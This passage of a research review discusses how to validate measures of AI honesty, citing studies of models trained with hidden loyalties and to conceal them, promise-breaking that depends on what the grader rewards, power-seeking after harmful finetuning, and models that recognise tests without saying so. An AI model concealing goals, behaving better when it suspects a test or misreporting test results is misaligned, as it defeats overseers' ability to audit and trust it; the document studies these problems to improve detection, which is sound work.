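Researchers can repeat the analysis leaving out one model family at a time, as Contreras did. They can also test whether the correlation holds within families, as *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) did by shuffling results only among related models. They should also check whether a result depends on a single model. In Ali's *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain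 answer letters, and it depended on one small Llama model.

### Ranking models or predicting one model's behaviour

Researchers probably couldn't find 194 sufficiently independent models. But many users don't need to rank models and only want to know when the one they already use is likely to lie. To predict that, researchers need to test the model in many situations.

The two purposes require different measures. Suppose model A lies in 5 per cent of situations and model B in 15 per cent. One honesty score for each model may be enough to choose between them, but it can't predict in which situations A will lie. Predicting that requires a measure with a separate reading for each situation, such as the model's stated intention or a probe's score before it answers. If A lies only when a deadline is close, a probe that detects close deadlines could predict its lies very well but might be useless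 for deciding whether A is more honest than B.

Researchers can write 200 situations much more easily than they can find 200 models, but 200 rewordings of one situation would not be enough. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and found that the similarity between paraphrases could triple the variance of a comparison. In that case, 180 answers give only about as much information as 60 independent ones. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), accounting for the similarity between related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.4 to 2.1 on average.

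Benosman's sample has a similar problem. Its 500 "personalities" were different combinations of traits assigned to GPT-4o. They are useful for studying how one model's answers vary between roles, but they are not 500 independent systems.

### What psychologists cannot do

Someone who takes an IAT twice may remember the first test, but a language model without a memory feature starts each conversation afresh. Researchers can therefore run the same scenario 100 times, then change one detail and run it 100 more. If a model admits a mistake in 95 of the first 100 runs, but in only 60 of the second 100, when the supervisor threatens to cancel the project, the threat almost certainly caused the drop.

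Researchers can also edit a model's internal activity. Steering along the direction of a good honesty probe should change how often the model breaks promises, but not how well it writes code or how often it refuses tasks. Højmark and colleagues describe a related result from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work in training, and steering against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

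Researchers can test a measure of an AI system's values by training a model to have a known value and seeing whether the measure detects it. This is their most useful advantage over psychologists, who cannot give a person a known amount of prejudice to test the IAT.

### Can measures detect planted values?

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They then trained each version on invented documents about one authority's preferences, such as a particular way of writing loops, and measured how much its code changed. This first method failed because the code changed about as much whichever authority the documents described. A version trained to please the leadership, for example, inferred that the leadership would want whatever EU law required.

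They therefore wrote documents in which two authorities wanted opposite things, and trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. On short coding tasks, this method identified the planted loyalty in all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two versions, but the third, which had been trained to please users, slightly favoured the grader.

Højmark and colleagues attribute that exception to the training, since this version had learned its loyalty least well. That is plausible, but researchers could use the same excuse for any measure that fails. They should decide in advance how strongly a model must show the planted value. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) did this for 13 models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. Only seven met its standard, which required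 a model to show the behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

Those models came from a larger collection by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model with various tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct:

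| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also had the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Also had the model write many messages as the user | 53.2% |
| Also wrote the openings of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Also steered the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or edited internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. Allowing ten guesses is generous because an investigator could make nine false accusations and still succeed.

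Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but it helped much less with models trained on examples of it. A measure that detects planted dishonesty may therefore miss dishonesty that develops in ordinary training. Detecting a well-planted value is only a first step towards validating a measure, though failing to detect one is strong evidence against it.

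Kaplan planted a change at several strengths. Qwen3.5-9B learned from 6,000 answers to medical questions, and the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Kaplan then tested how often each version turned down resources or power that it didn't need. The first two rows show the change in percentage points compared with the version trained only on correct answers:

| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
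|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Behaviour with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading of power-seeking, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 100% |

At 75 per cent, a company that tested the model only with reasoning on would have found no clear change, although with reasoning off the model was much more likely to seek power or resources. The internal reading detected the change, but training on correct advice alone, which did not make the model behave worse, had already moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then did. The reading was therefore sensitive but had poor discriminant validity. For the honesty study, researchers should test the model with reasoning on and off, and compare it with a version that had the same amount of harmless training.

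### Versions, roles and models that recognise a test

A validated measure may stop working when the model changes. Alexander and Kling could use the two newest models in their study only under undated names, so anyone who repeats the study may get a different model. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Researchers should record the exact version and date, and repeat the main checks after each update.

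Roles create a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues told every model in their tests that it was PRISM-4, a fictional system, so their results apply to the models in that role. A company's instructions to its sales assistant might make an otherwise honest model evasive. The honesty study should use the instructions the model will have when deployed, and include several other roles to see how much the role affects the results.

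The hardest problem is that a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues used the promise-breaking task to test versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. They trained some copies of a late version to believe that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and other copies to believe the reverse. The first group broke the promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, and an ordinary honesty test might not have revealed this.

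Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

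Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect unspoken recognition of tests inside a model. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared on 99.7 per cent of questions from a standard exam for models and on 5 per cent of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers told the model that it was in a test, the sign appeared on 94.3 per cent of the harmful requests.

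Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's earlier internal activity, using ten probes, 22 readings from a method that translates activity into words, and a model trained to answer questions about activity. None worked reliably, even though they consider this an easy case. If such tools don't detect that a model doubted a scenario, that is therefore weak evidence that the model took it to be real.

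Researchers can at least check whether results depend on how artificial a scenario looks. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions at about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. The questions that looked most like tests didn't show smaller changes, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a model might have treated nearly all the questions as tests.

A better criterion would be the model's behaviour in ordinary work, where it has no staged scenario to recognise. For example, when a model writes software for a real user and reports that all the tests passed, researchers can compare the report with the log. They would need the user's permission and, since lies may be rare, many cases.
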